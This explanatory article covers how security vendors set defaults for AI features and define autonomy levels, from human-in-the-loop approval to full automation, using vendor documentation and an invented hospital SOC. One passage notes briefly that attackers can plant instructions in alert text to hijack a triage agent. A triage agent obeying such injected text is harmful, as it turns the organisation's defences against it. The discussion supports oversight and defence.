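# Default-off AI features and levels of autonomy in security products

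## What security AI does and who controls it

Security products use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort warnings of possible attacks, investigate them and sometimes act on them, for example by cutting a computer off the network. Vendors and their customers must decide which of these features start out inactive and which actions the software may take without a person's approval. A feature is default-off if it stays inactive until someone with authority switches it on. An autonomy level is a setting or category that defines what the AI may do before a person must act.

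*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that AI has been used in cybersecurity for decades. Large language models (LLMs) are newer. They are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions and operate other software. Chatbots built on LLMs answer an analyst's questions. Vendors are now moving on to agents, which do part of the analyst's work themselves.

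### The team and its tools

An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that handles alerts, which are notices from security products that something may be an attack. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American not-for-profit, describes the work as monitoring, detecting, analysing, responding to and recovering from attacks. Large organisations often put all of this under one authority, while in a small college or a local government it may be an extra duty for people with other jobs.

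Much of a SOC's data comes from endpoint protection, software that runs on each laptop, server or other device (an "endpoint") and watches what programs do there. Antivirus is the familiar kind, and newer products also record activity and let an operator isolate the device remotely. MITRE rates endpoint data as generally clearer than network traffic for confirming that an intruder has got in.

*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) defines two further systems that sit behind the endpoints. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects activity records, or logs, from across the network, applies rules and filters to them, and raises alerts. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs "playbooks", scripts that carry out predefined actions when specific events occur, such as isolating the machine where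 the trouble began. The Centre advises organisations to get the SIEM alerting accurately before they add a SOAR. A playbook triggered by an inaccurate alert can interrupt a working service.

Many organisations pay a managed-service provider to do some or all of this. The provider watches the customer's alerts, often around the clock, and may also act on them. The security vendor Sophos sells such a service as managed detection and response (MDR).

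### One alert, from detection to response

In an invented example, a program on a hospital group's radiology workstation starts reading stored passwords out of the computer's memory at two in the morning, and the endpoint software records it. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call any such observable occurrence an event in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST. Logins and software updates are events too. People cannot read every event, so Nelson and colleagues recommend using software to filter them down to a subset fit for human analysis. In the hospital example, the program's activity matches a detection rule, and an alert enters the SOC's queue.

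The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert reflects a real threat or is a false alarm caused by harmless activity, and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. They recommend weighing factors such as how critical the machine is, how far the suspicious activity has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. For the radiology workstation, the analyst would want to know whether a technician had booked a security test that night and whether the machine can reach the scanners.

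If triage doesn't rule out the alert, somebody investigates. They work out the sequence of events, which accounts and machines were involved, and whether the intruder has moved elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search at this stage can leave an attack running unnoticed on other machines.

The next step is the response action, a change made to stop the threat. The hospital might isolate the workstation, disable the account that ran the program or, in a phishing case, delete an email. Isolation also leaves the radiographer without the workstation, which is acceptable if an intruder is on it. If the program was the technician's booked test, the isolation is a wrong action, meaning a response against something harmless.

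AI can be used at each of these points. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, offers separate agents for several jobs. Its Detection Builder agent helps write and tune the searches that raise alerts. Another agent summarises what a suspicious script does. The Guided Response agent identifies and runs response actions through the SOAR, and the Automation Builder agent helps build the playbooks themselves. The Triage agent starts work on an alert without waiting for a request. According to Splunk, by the time an analyst opens the alert, the agent has searched for evidence and recommended a verdict with its reasons. The verdict can be true positive, false positive or "benign positive", the usual term for a correct detection of activity that turns out to be innocent, such as the technician's test.

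Vendors disagree about what work remains for the analyst. Tim Leehealey, an executive at the platform vendor Strike48, wants agents to assemble the context around an alert so that analysts can spend their time judging it. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the vendor Prophet Security describes an agent that investigates every alert and reaches a verdict, which the analyst then reviews. Both companies have a product to sell. Deciding a case is a different job from reviewing an agent's decision, so customers should know which of the two a product leaves to their analysts.

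### A thousand alerts a day

The invented hospital group gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real threats. Its AI flags 29 of the alerts for a person and closes the other 971. Nine of the flagged alerts are real threats. The tenth real threat is a missed threat, meaning one that the AI closes as a false alarm.

| | Real threats | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person | 9 | 20 | 29 |
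| Closed by the AI | 1 | 970 | 971 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The appeal is that staff read 29 alerts instead of 1,000. But nobody at the hospital will see the tenth threat unless someone reviews the closed alerts.

The invented hospital's queue is modest compared with the tens of thousands of alerts a day that a SOC often receives, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on teams of LLM agents for triage. *CORTEX* cites empirical studies with false-alarm rates approaching 99 per cent and industry reports with rates of 40 to 45 per cent. The surveys probably differed in what they counted as false. The hospital example uses a rate near 99 per cent, in line with *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which holds that the vast majority of alerts correspond to no actionable threat. If only 40 per cent were false, the same 1,000 alerts would contain 600 real threats, and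 it would be unreasonable to let software close 971 of the alerts. A customer should therefore measure its own false-alarm rate before accepting an argument for automatic closing.

### What "AI" may mean

Three quite different technologies go by the name of AI in security products.

The simplest form is scripted automation, such as a SOAR playbook. A person writes the steps in advance, and the same alert always triggers the same steps. If a playbook isolates the wrong workstation, an engineer can find the line responsible.

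Machine-learning detection uses a statistical model, trained on past activity, to score new activity by how suspicious or unusual it looks. One common type learns each user's habits and flags departures from them, such as a payroll clerk logging in to a database server at night. By 2022, MITRE was listing this kind of behaviour analytics among the ordinary tools of a SOC. These models produce a score or an alert, and someone else investigates.

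An LLM agent investigates, and it can choose each step based on what the last one found. It combines a language model with tools, data sources, memory and a way of planning, according to TechInformed's summary of recent government guidance. In the test environment built for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an agent starts from a single alert, searches a live SIEM for evidence and then decides whether to escalate. In *CORTEX*, one agent identifies the relevant line of investigation, others query the logs, and another weighs the evidence and makes the decision. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* tests a more limited design, in which models choose some of their own actions inside a largely fixed pipeline. One of its research questions is how much the results vary when the models process identical input, which a playbook would handle the same way each time.

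*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares how a fixed-rule script and an AI agent triaged the same six synthetic alerts. The agent could read data and recommend a decision but could not change anything. It escalated an attack on a critical web server, and it closed an alert about an unusual web request after tracing the request to an internal software build system. The agent caught a threat that the script missed. Because the test used only six alerts, it illustrates how the two methods differ but is not evidence of how either would perform in a hospital.

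A request to turn off "the AI" can be ambiguous because a product may use more than one kind. GitGuardian's *AI settings* calls "AI features" an umbrella term. The product has a switch that stops all calls to external language models, but the company's own machine-learning models keep running. A manager who uses that switch and tells the board that the AI is off is therefore giving it incorrect information.

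### Whether a feature runs, and how far it may act

People often confuse two settings. One determines whether a feature runs at all. The other determines what it may do once it is running.

On 31 March 2021, antivirus software at Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, on the first workstation the attackers had infected. The software blocked neither tool because it was in monitoring mode, according to BornCity's *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*. On 14 May the attackers' ransomware encrypted data and caused widespread disruption. The setting was not solely to blame, since people had six weeks to act on the alert. But checking only whether the antivirus was switched on would not have revealed that it was in monitoring mode.

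Some products give each setting its own control. Splunk's *Turn on or turn off the Triage agent* describes a switch that turns the agent's review of alerts on or off. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a setting for how much a running feature may do without approval. Full automation acts immediately, while semi-automation holds some actions for approval. However, Microsoft's "attack disruption" feature, which contains devices and accounts during an attack, can still act without manual approval on device groups set to semi-automation.

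The usual vocabulary for the second setting is borrowed from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted armed robots by whether a human commands each use of force, oversees the robot and can override it, or has no part in the matter. Carried over to security products, the terms mean the following:

- Human in the loop: a person approves each action before it takes effect.
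- Human on the loop: the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: the AI acts and no person takes part. Some writers, among them DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also say "off the loop".

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough. That warning applies equally to security products.

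The terms are also ambiguous because, as *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, complains, many people who use them never specify which loop they mean. Suppose the hospital's AI needs a person's approval before it isolates any computer, but closes 971 alerts a day that nobody looks at again. A human is in the loop for response actions but out of the loop for triage, so a salesman could truthfully describe the product either way.

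Product labels also need careful reading. Praetorian's *AI Feature Toggles* describes a feature in the company's security product labeled "human in the loop". The feature answers questions about the customer's data and leaves any action to the customer, so there is no AI action for anyone to approve. Acting on the customer's behalf requires a separate switch, which Praetorian labels "human on the loop".

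### Who holds the settings

The vendor may control the AI settings. Praetorian's customers can see the state of each AI switch but cannot change it. The switch is labeled "Managed by Praetorian", and customers must contact the company to have it changed. Microsoft likewise sets the automated investigation options in Defender for Business, and customers cannot change them.

A managed-service provider may control these settings instead. Sophos lets its partners, firms that run security for their own clients, choose how the Sophos team should respond to active threats. A hospital served by such a partner might never see the setting that determines whether its computers can be taken offline without a call first.

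More often, the customer's administrator is in control. To use Splunk's Triage agent, a person needs a role with a particular permission, and the organisation must already have turned on Splunk's AI Assistant. According to Microsoft, an administrator sets the automation level in Defender for Endpoint separately for each group of devices, so office laptops and scanner consoles can have different levels. An organisation may have more administrators with this kind of control than a manager expects. Microsoft lists eight roles that can configure attack disruption, including Helpdesk Administrator.

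Analysts usually work with settings that other people chose, and they are the first to find out when a setting is wrong. They accept or reject the AI's verdicts. If the autonomy level requires approval, analysts with permission also approve or refuse the AI's pending actions.

### Speed, control and accountability

Three aims pull against one another in all of these settings: speed of triage, customer control and accountability.

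The argument for responding quickly is that attackers can move quickly. The DFIR Report's *Conti Ransomware* (2021) describes an intrusion in which the attackers encrypted every system within two and a half hours of Cobalt Strike appearing on the network. The first infection had occurred just over two days earlier, which was enough time for a careful analyst to act. But once Cobalt Strike appeared, leaving an alert for the morning shift would have been too slow.

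Customer control lets the organisation that lives with the consequences decide what may happen on its network. Its own staff generally know which machines matter and what normal work looks like, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre contrasts this knowledge with the blind spots of outsourcing. Customer control also slows the response. Sophos' *MDR threat response* gives the example of an active ransomware attack. In Authorize mode, the Sophos team neutralises the attack and then informs the customer. In Collaborate mode, it first needs written permission from someone who may be on holiday without a laptop. Customers can tick a box that lets Sophos act if nobody answers the phone, but they then give up control in the cases where exercising it would take longest.

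Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for a missed threat or a wrong action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells customers to check how a provider's contract divides responsibility and liability for detection and response. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists "accountability gaps" among the risks of AI agents in its notice of joint guidance from agencies in five countries. Keven Knight, chief executive of the managed-security firm Talion, tells Leehealey that an analyst's accountability "cannot be transferred". Even if he is right, the wrong person can be held accountable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that human's control, and that the law should avoid scapegoating that person.

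At two in the morning, the hospital cannot have all three in full. If it has authorised isolation in advance, the AI takes the radiology workstation off the network within moments, without a decision by anyone on duty. If it requires approval, an on-call technician who has just woken up must decide, knowing only what is in the AI's summary, and will have to answer for the result.

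## Choosing which AI features start switched off

What the hospital's AI may do at two in the morning depends on settings that somebody chose months earlier, or that nobody ever touched. An untouched setting keeps the value the vendor gave it, so in practice the vendor often makes the decision. Asking whether "the AI" is off by default is too coarse, because a product may have at least five separate things to switch:

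- Sending data to a model: alerts, logs or emails go to a language model, which may run on another company's servers.
- Using data for training: the vendor keeps some of that material to improve its models.
- Answering questions: an analyst asks, the AI replies, and nothing else happens.
- Triaging unprompted: the AI takes up alerts as they arrive and gives a verdict on each.
- Acting: the AI carries out response actions.

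A hospital could reasonably let analysts ask the AI to explain a suspicious script and still refuse to let the vendor train on its logs. Blanket promises about AI obscure the difference between these two uses. The security vendor CybSafe tells customers that AI is "never switched on by default", which is clear enough but applies only until the customer opts in. CybSafe also promises never to train third-party models on customer data, but a careful buyer would ask whether it trains its own models on that data.

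### Praetorian's four switches

Praetorian has four separate switches for its AI features. AI Inference lets the assistant use the account's data to answer questions. AI Agents lets it take actions such as triaging vulnerabilities. AI Autonomy enables autonomous penetration testing, in which software attacks the customer's own systems to find weaknesses. AI Training allows the use of account data to improve models.

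Agents depends on Inference, and Training depends on Agents. Turning Inference off also turns off Agents and Training, and when Inference is turned back on, they stay off until someone turns each one on again. This prevents a feature from returning unnoticed. Autonomy is independent of all three. A customer could easily mistake Inference for the main AI switch, ask for it to be turned off, and still have autonomous penetration testing running.

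Turning a switch on requires confirmation, while turning one off takes effect immediately. This is sensible because accidentally turning a switch on exposes data or starts an agent, while accidentally turning one off usually causes some inconvenience. But only Praetorian's staff can operate the switches, so a customer who wants to stop an agent on a Sunday has to reach them first.

Praetorian describes Agents and Autonomy as off until enabled, but doesn't say whether the other two switches start on or off. Praetorian's *AI Settings and Configuration* describes an earlier scheme in which inference started on, agents started off, and training was opt-in. Inference was a true master switch in that scheme, since no AI could run without it. A separate switch, AI Automation, controlled background agents that triaged findings unprompted, and it started on for new customers. The current four switches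 don't include a separate one for background triage.

The training default in the earlier scheme is also easy to misread. Praetorian named the underlying setting "disable_aiml_training" and gave its default as "Disabled", which could mean that training is disabled or that the block on training is disabled. Only the accompanying explanation that training is opt-in shows that the first reading is correct. An administrator who checks settings through a script should confirm what each value does before reporting that a feature is off.

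### What other vendors switch on

Splunk is the most restrained of the large vendors compared here. An administrator must turn on the AI features in its Enterprise Security product, according to Splunk's *Opt in or out of AI training and fine-turning*, and Splunk doesn't train on customers' AI data unless they opt in. Administrators can also turn the triage agent on or off for particular detections. The agent works only with frontier models, the most capable on the market, and customers can't run it on models hosted by Splunk instead, which matters for data protection. Splunk tells customers whose deployment can't accept this to leave the agent off.

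Google's agent for triage and investigation began as an opt-in preview. WendyWillner (2025), in *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, a post by a Google employee, told customers of the two eligible editions to click an opt-in button, after which automatic investigations would start. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, described the agent as generally available on 9 June 2026. It is still opt-in, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, but opting in also turns on automatic triage. Unless an administrator narrows the criteria, the agent investigates every alert from a long list of supported sources, starting five minutes after the alert appears. A customer who wanted to try the agent only on request would have to opt in and then turn off automatic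 investigations.

ServiceNow, whose software many organisations use to track incidents and repairs, goes further. Its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* lists six AI skills for security incidents that have been on by default since 20 January 2026. They summarise an incident, recommend actions, find correlations, draft resolution notes, write a post-incident analysis and assess how well staff handled the incident. All six produce text for a person to read. The list also includes a workflow called "Manage alerts autonomously", but it belongs to ServiceNow's IT operations product, not its security product.

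When an existing ServiceNow customer upgrades, a skill that an administrator once turned on and then off again stays off. A skill that nobody ever turned on becomes active, unless an administrator has changed its roles. Suppose the hospital's administrator read about incident summaries last year, decided against them and left the setting untouched. The upgrade would turn them on, as if the administrator had never considered them. To keep them off, the administrator would have had to turn the skill on and then off again, or change its roles.

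According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI assets*, the company also collects its AI's inputs and outputs, and people's edits to them, unless the customer opts out. *Configuring Now Assist for Security Incident Response* adds that the customer must opt out separately on every instance, meaning each copy of the system it runs. For example, a hospital that opts out only on its main system still shares data from its test copy.

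### Security Copilot arrives with the licence

Microsoft made the largest change of this kind in 2026. It used to sell Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff with a set of agents attached, as a separate product. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Get ready for security agents* (2025) announced that Microsoft 365 E5, the company's top business subscription, would include the assistant. The rollout was delayed, or at least spread out. Microsoft's FAQ gave 5 January 2026 as the date for automatic inclusion, but a notice of 25 March (Microsoft, 2026) described a phased rollout between 20 April and 30 June.

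Eligible customers receive the assistant automatically. Microsoft creates a workspace and computing capacity, and selects where to store the data and process the prompts. Nine administrative roles, from Global Administrator to Purview Data Governance Administrator, automatically gain owner access to the assistant. By default, the assistant can access data in Microsoft 365 services, but Microsoft's staff cannot review customer data to check the product or build the company's security model.

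According to Microsoft's list, its agents don't start automatically, and the organisation must set up and deploy them. Setting up Microsoft's alert triage agent also activates three plugins, which connect it to data and tools, without further action. An exception is a detection agent that runs inside Defender, Microsoft's family of security products. It was on by default for eligible customers during its public preview, and Microsoft says that they can disable it once billing begins. An E5 customer may therefore have an agent running that nobody set up.

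Microsoft's descriptions also conflict. According to its privacy page for the product, which uses the older name Copilot for Security, Microsoft turns data sharing on by default. The default may depend on how the customer acquired the product, or one page may be out of date. Customers can check their own setting on the Owner settings page.

| Product | On without the customer's action | Waits for the customer |
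|---|---|---|
| Splunk Enterprise Security | None of the AI features | AI Assistant, then the triage agent; use of data for training |
| Google Cloud triage agent | Nothing before opt-in | Opt-in, which also starts automatic investigations |
| ServiceNow Security Incident Response | Six skills that write summaries, notes and advice; data sharing | Other security skills, such as shift-handover notes |
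| Microsoft Security Copilot with E5 | Workspace, capacity, roles, access to Microsoft 365 data; one detection agent in preview | The other agents; human review of customer data |

None of these defaults lets a new language model isolate a computer by itself. Vendors are more willing to turn on AI that reads and writes than AI that takes action. However, Microsoft has let one older, narrower form of automation act by default since 2020.

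### How Defender moved from approval to automation

When Microsoft Defender for Endpoint raises an alert, it can start an automated investigation of the machine. The investigation examines files, processes, services and other possible evidence, and classifies each item as malicious, suspicious or clean. It then prepares a remediation action to remove or contain each malicious item. The product has five automation levels, which determine whether that action waits for approval.

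Microsoft introduced the feature with approval required for every remediation, then changed the default in two steps. Customer accounts, or "tenants", created on or after 16 August 2020 started on full automation. On 17 January 2021, a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that existing tenants that had opted into public previews would also move to full automation from 16 February, unless their administrators chose otherwise. Customers who had already set an automation level for particular groups of devices kept it.

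Microsoft gave several reasons. It had improved the accuracy of its malware detection and the infrastructure behind the investigations, and had added a way to undo a remediation on one device or across the organisation. It had also seen thousands of cases in which customers with full automation contained a threat, while others stayed at high risk because actions were waiting for approval. Microsoft said full automation would also free security staff for other work. Over the previous year, it reported, organisations on full automation had 40 per cent more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels.

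Older tenants that had neither joined the previews nor defined device groups continued to require approval. Microsoft lets a pending action lapse after seven days, with the same result as a refusal. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post, found the same rule and the same split by date in Microsoft's documentation on 31 August 2026. Everywan points out that in a tenant from 2018 that nobody has adjusted, Defender may have spent years finding malware and proposing removals that nobody approved. Everywan sells managed security and profits from that worry, but its reasoning follows from the rule.

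In September 2026 Microsoft removed the separate automated investigation. Microsoft (2026) had announced on 1 July that detection and response would run as part of its always-on antivirus, that staff could no longer start an investigation by hand, and that scripts that started one would stop working. Microsoft described the change as part of a continuing effort to take the burden of protection off its customers.

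### What the 40 per cent figure can support

Microsoft compared customers who had full automation with customers who did not, and those groups may already have differed in many ways. Customers who chose full automation in 2020 may have had more devices, more skilled administrators or better data from their machines. Customers who had it by default were newer, because the default depended on when the account began.

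Differences in exposure to malware alone could explain the whole gap. If one group of customers meets 140 malware samples in a year, another meets 100, and both remove every sample, the first group removes 40 per cent more even though automation contributed nothing to the difference. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the number of customers, devices or malware samples found, so a reader can't rule this out. The figure also counts only malware removals, but a customer deciding whether to let software delete files needs to know how often it deletes harmless ones.

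Some of the gap is probably real. If an action lapses after seven days without approval, customers who don't check the queue will remove less malware than customers who don't need to, though how much less is unknown. Microsoft was unusually well placed to find out because of its cut-off date. Tenants created in the first half of August 2020 should closely resemble those created in the second half, apart from the default they received. Comparing removals and wrong actions in those two groups would have been far more persuasive.

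The figure is also old. It appeared in January 2021 as a finding from "the past year", and Everywan saw it in the documentation with the same description in August 2026, so the data is almost certainly the same. A customer should treat the figure as a vendor's observation from about 2020, made with the detection methods and malware of that time.

### The case for starting off

The simplest argument for starting an AI feature switched off is consent. A hospital's administrator, data-protection officer and clinical managers face different risks from the feature, and if it arrives switched on, none of them can object beforehand. The ServiceNow upgrade rule is an example of how a vendor can treat silence as consent.

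The case for starting a feature switched off is stronger when the feature collects customer data, because switching it off later doesn't bring the data back. If the hospital opts into training and later changes its mind, Splunk stops using new data for that purpose but does not delete what it has already collected. Where the data is processed also matters. If Microsoft stores a customer's data in the European Union, it processes that customer's prompts there. It may process other customers' prompts in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, or Australia and New Zealand, depending partly on where it has spare processors. A British hospital might have promised its patients that their data would be processed in fewer places. European data protection law also has its own requirements for defaults, so starting a feature switched off can be a legal obligation.

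Cost also matters, because automatic triage uses up Security Tokens, the unit Google uses to measure its agents' work. Google Cloud's *Google SecOps Agentic SOC Security Tokens pricing and billing* describes a daily allowance for customers on the higher subscriptions and none for the Enterprise edition. Customers on the allowance alone can't start new investigations once it runs out, so a badly tuned rule that raises hundreds of pointless alerts could use up the day's tokens before a real threat arrives. Customers who buy more tokens also pay for overage unless they set a limit. Google requires them to activate paid use separately for each tenant, so that test systems don't run up charges. Microsoft's E5 allowance is 400 compute units a month for every 1,000 users, with a planned price of $6 for each additional unit.

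An AI feature also gives attackers a new target. An agent that triages alerts reads text that attackers wrote, such as file names, commands and the bodies of phishing emails. Attackers can put instructions in that text, hoping the model will follow them, a technique called prompt injection. How much an attacker gains depends on what the agent can access. ServiceNow gives the agents it installs predefined roles and lets customers restrict them, but this does little to protect customers who don't know the agents are there.

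Lastly, a customer needs time to test. Google says its agent has investigated more than five million alerts and reduces a 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. TechInformed noted that Google's announcement gives no false-positive rates and no detailed criteria for when containing a threat requires a person's approval. A hospital has to measure the error rate on its own alerts. Google's free trial, which ran from April to June 2026 according to Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC trial details*, gave Enterprise customers up to five automatic investigations an hour. That is at most 120 a day, or about one in eight of the invented hospital's alerts. That would have been a useful sample, but only if somebody had planned the test before the trial began.

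### The case for starting on

The first argument against switching features off by default is that some customers will never open the settings page. Everywan describes a forty-person company whose head of IT also repairs the printers. Such a company won't review autonomy levels, so if the vendor leaves a useful protection off, the company goes without it, while the large bank that needed it least turns it on. Ireland's health service was in a similar position in 2021, when its antivirus was only monitoring.

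Attackers are also moving faster. TechInformed cites a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which found that the median time between attackers breaking in and handing the victim over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The handover comes before the network is encrypted, so some defences have longer than 22 seconds to work. But a default that waits for a person works only if someone is watching, and small organisations have nobody watching at night.

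Two studies suggest that people usually leave defaults alone. In *Do users change their settings?*, the usability researcher Jared Spool (2011) examined the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5 per cent had changed anything. The best-known study of a consequential default, *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), looked at retirement saving at a large American company. Participation was 49 per cent among new employees who had to sign up, and 86 per cent among those hired after the company began enrolling new staff automatically, with the right to leave.

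*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. The average effect of defaults was 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three-quarters. Results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that making an option the default made people less likely to choose it.

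Researchers dispute how much publication bias inflates these averages. Journals more readily print studies that find an effect, so the average of published studies tends to be too high. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of "nudges", which include defaults, reminders, labels and other changes to how choices are presented, and found an average effect of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the same data with a correction for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04, which is close to nothing. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found that nudges in academic journals raised the targeted behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average. The average was 1.4 points across all trials, published and unpublished, by two American nudge units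 that work with government.

The correction for selective publishing applies to nudges as a group, so a near-zero average across reminders, letters and defaults does not mean that defaults have no effect. Selective publishing is also hard to accept as the explanation for a jump from 49 to 86 per cent at one company. But the published averages for defaults are likely to be too high, and none of this research observed security administrators, whose job includes checking settings. The safest reading is that a large share of customers, especially small ones, will keep the default. Vendors have the data to measure that share by counting the tenants that have never changed a setting, and that count would be more useful here than any of the meta-analyses.

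### What "secure by default" asks for

Both sides can cite official guidance. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, CISA and partner agencies (2023) ask manufacturers to make products secure out of the box. They say the most important protections should be on from the start at no extra charge, and customers should get a warning when they weaken them. A vendor that wants its AI to remove malware automatically has some grounds for citing this guidance.

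Those who want AI features off by default can cite an older and equally well-established principle, least functionality. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes it as a control, under which an organisation configures its systems to provide only the capabilities its work requires. Attackers can target any service that is running. An assistant that can access the hospital's Microsoft 365 data, but that nobody there requested, is hard to justify under this principle.

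The two principles conflict less when each feature is considered separately. Malware removal is a protection, since a known attack succeeds without it, whereas a chat assistant is a capability whose absence slows analysts down. Training on customer data does not directly protect that customer, so "secure by default" is not a reason to switch it on. Unprompted triage is harder to decide because it protects organisations that would otherwise leave alerts unread but can also miss threats. CISA's condition about price also matters here, because a protection that stops when the tokens run out is not available to every customer by default.

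### Setting the defaults switch by switch

A customer can work through the decision in an afternoon for one product, and a vendor can use the same steps before a release.

1. List every AI switch with its present state, taken from the live console. Vendors' documentation can lag or contradict itself, as Microsoft's does on data sharing. Include switches that the vendor operates, and note which ones go off together.
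2. For each switch, write down what the organisation could not undo. Data already sent or used for training belongs here. So does an hour without a scanner.
3. Write down what happens if the switch stays off and nobody revisits it. "Analysts read the logs themselves" is a tolerable answer. "Malware stays on the machine until someone clicks" is not, unless someone has the job of clicking.
4. Choose the starting position, name the person who may change it, and record refusals as well as approvals. Where an upgrade treats an untouched switch as undecided, make the refusal in a form the product recognises.
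5. Check that turning the feature off is quick and that somebody on duty can do it. If only the vendor can, get a response time in writing.

For the invented hospital, with a small security team and patients' data in its logs, the result might look like this:

| Switch | Starting position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Using data for training | Off | A deliberate decision by whoever answers for the data |
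| Sending data to a model | Off | Approval of which data goes, where the vendor processes it and how long it stays |
| Answering questions | Off until the hospital approves the sending, then on | Little further risk if the assistant can only read what the analyst may read |
| Triaging unprompted | Off, then on for a few detections, with a person still reading each alert | Measured errors on the hospital's own alerts |
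| Acting | On for removing known malware where undo works; off for everything else | A separate decision for each kind of action |

A two-person firm with no one on duty at night could reasonably start with unprompted triage switched on, because otherwise no one would read the alerts.

Changing a default for existing customers needs more care than setting one for new customers, because existing customers have built routines around the old one. Microsoft gave preview customers 30 days' notice before the move to full automation in 2021, and two months' notice before it removed manual investigations in 2026. For Security Copilot, Microsoft promised 30 days' notice in its FAQ, but only seven days before each tenant's activation in its March 2026 notice. Seven days is too short for a hospital whose committee on system changes meets once a month.

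Thirty days' notice is a reasonable minimum for a feature that reads or writes, and sixty days' for one that acts or that breaks customers' scripts. An urgent protection against an attack already under way can justify less. Notice should go to a named person as well as to the general message feed. Everywan suspects that most small firms never saw the 2026 announcement in that feed. The notice should give the date, the old and new settings, and the steps for keeping the old one. Settings that customers chose explicitly should stay in place, as they did for Defender customers who had set levels for their device groups. Notice alone, however long, should not be enough to start training on a customer's data, because a customer who misses the message can't get the data back.

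## Defining the levels of autonomy

The invented hospital starts with removal of known malware switched on and all other response actions switched off. Most of the useful settings lie between on and off. For example, the AI might recommend isolating a workstation, prepare the isolation and wait for approval, or isolate the workstation and report it afterwards. Vendors and researchers arrange these settings into numbered levels, but the same number can mean different things on different lists.

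### Ten levels for undersea robots

The idea comes from remote-controlled machines on the seabed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways for an operator and a computer to share control. In the shortened form that most later writers use, they are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
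3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to refuse, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it judges that it should.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

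The most important step is from Level 5 to Level 6. Both levels let the person refuse, but if the person is asleep, the computer does nothing at Level 5 and goes ahead at Level 6. The hospital's radiology workstation would stay on the network at Level 5 and lose its connection at Level 6.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They separated four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each kind has its own level, so one product can operate at several levels at once.

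The hospital's AI, for example, searches the logs and reaches a verdict without asking anyone, which is a high level of autonomy for gathering and analysing information. It needs approval before it isolates anything, which is Level 5. It closes alerts at Level 8, because people find out about a closed alert only if they look.

Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for recording what an organisation's AI agents may do, sets an autonomy level for each kind of action. Zeltser quotes Jim Reavis, co-founder of the Cloud Security Alliance, who asked whether one system "might warrant Level 3 autonomy for some actions and Level 1 for others".

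### Three ladders for security teams

Recent autonomy ladders for security draw more on cars than on submarines. The SAE J3016 standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full, and two of the three ladders below adapt it. The comparison fits poorly for a SOC with no night shift. The standard's middle level, "conditional" automation, requires someone in the driver's seat who is ready to take over when prompted, and such a SOC has nobody to do that overnight.

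*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the AI scores alerts and suggests actions. At Level 2, it prepares responses and waits for approval of the critical ones. At Level 3, it removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates computers by itself, and analysts step in when it flags something uncertain or new. At Level 4, it handles whole incidents, including recovery, and people audit its work periodically.

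Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λ weights determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains its output, how well it has performed and how certain it is. An autonomy score of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to Level 2, and 0.9 or more to Level 4.

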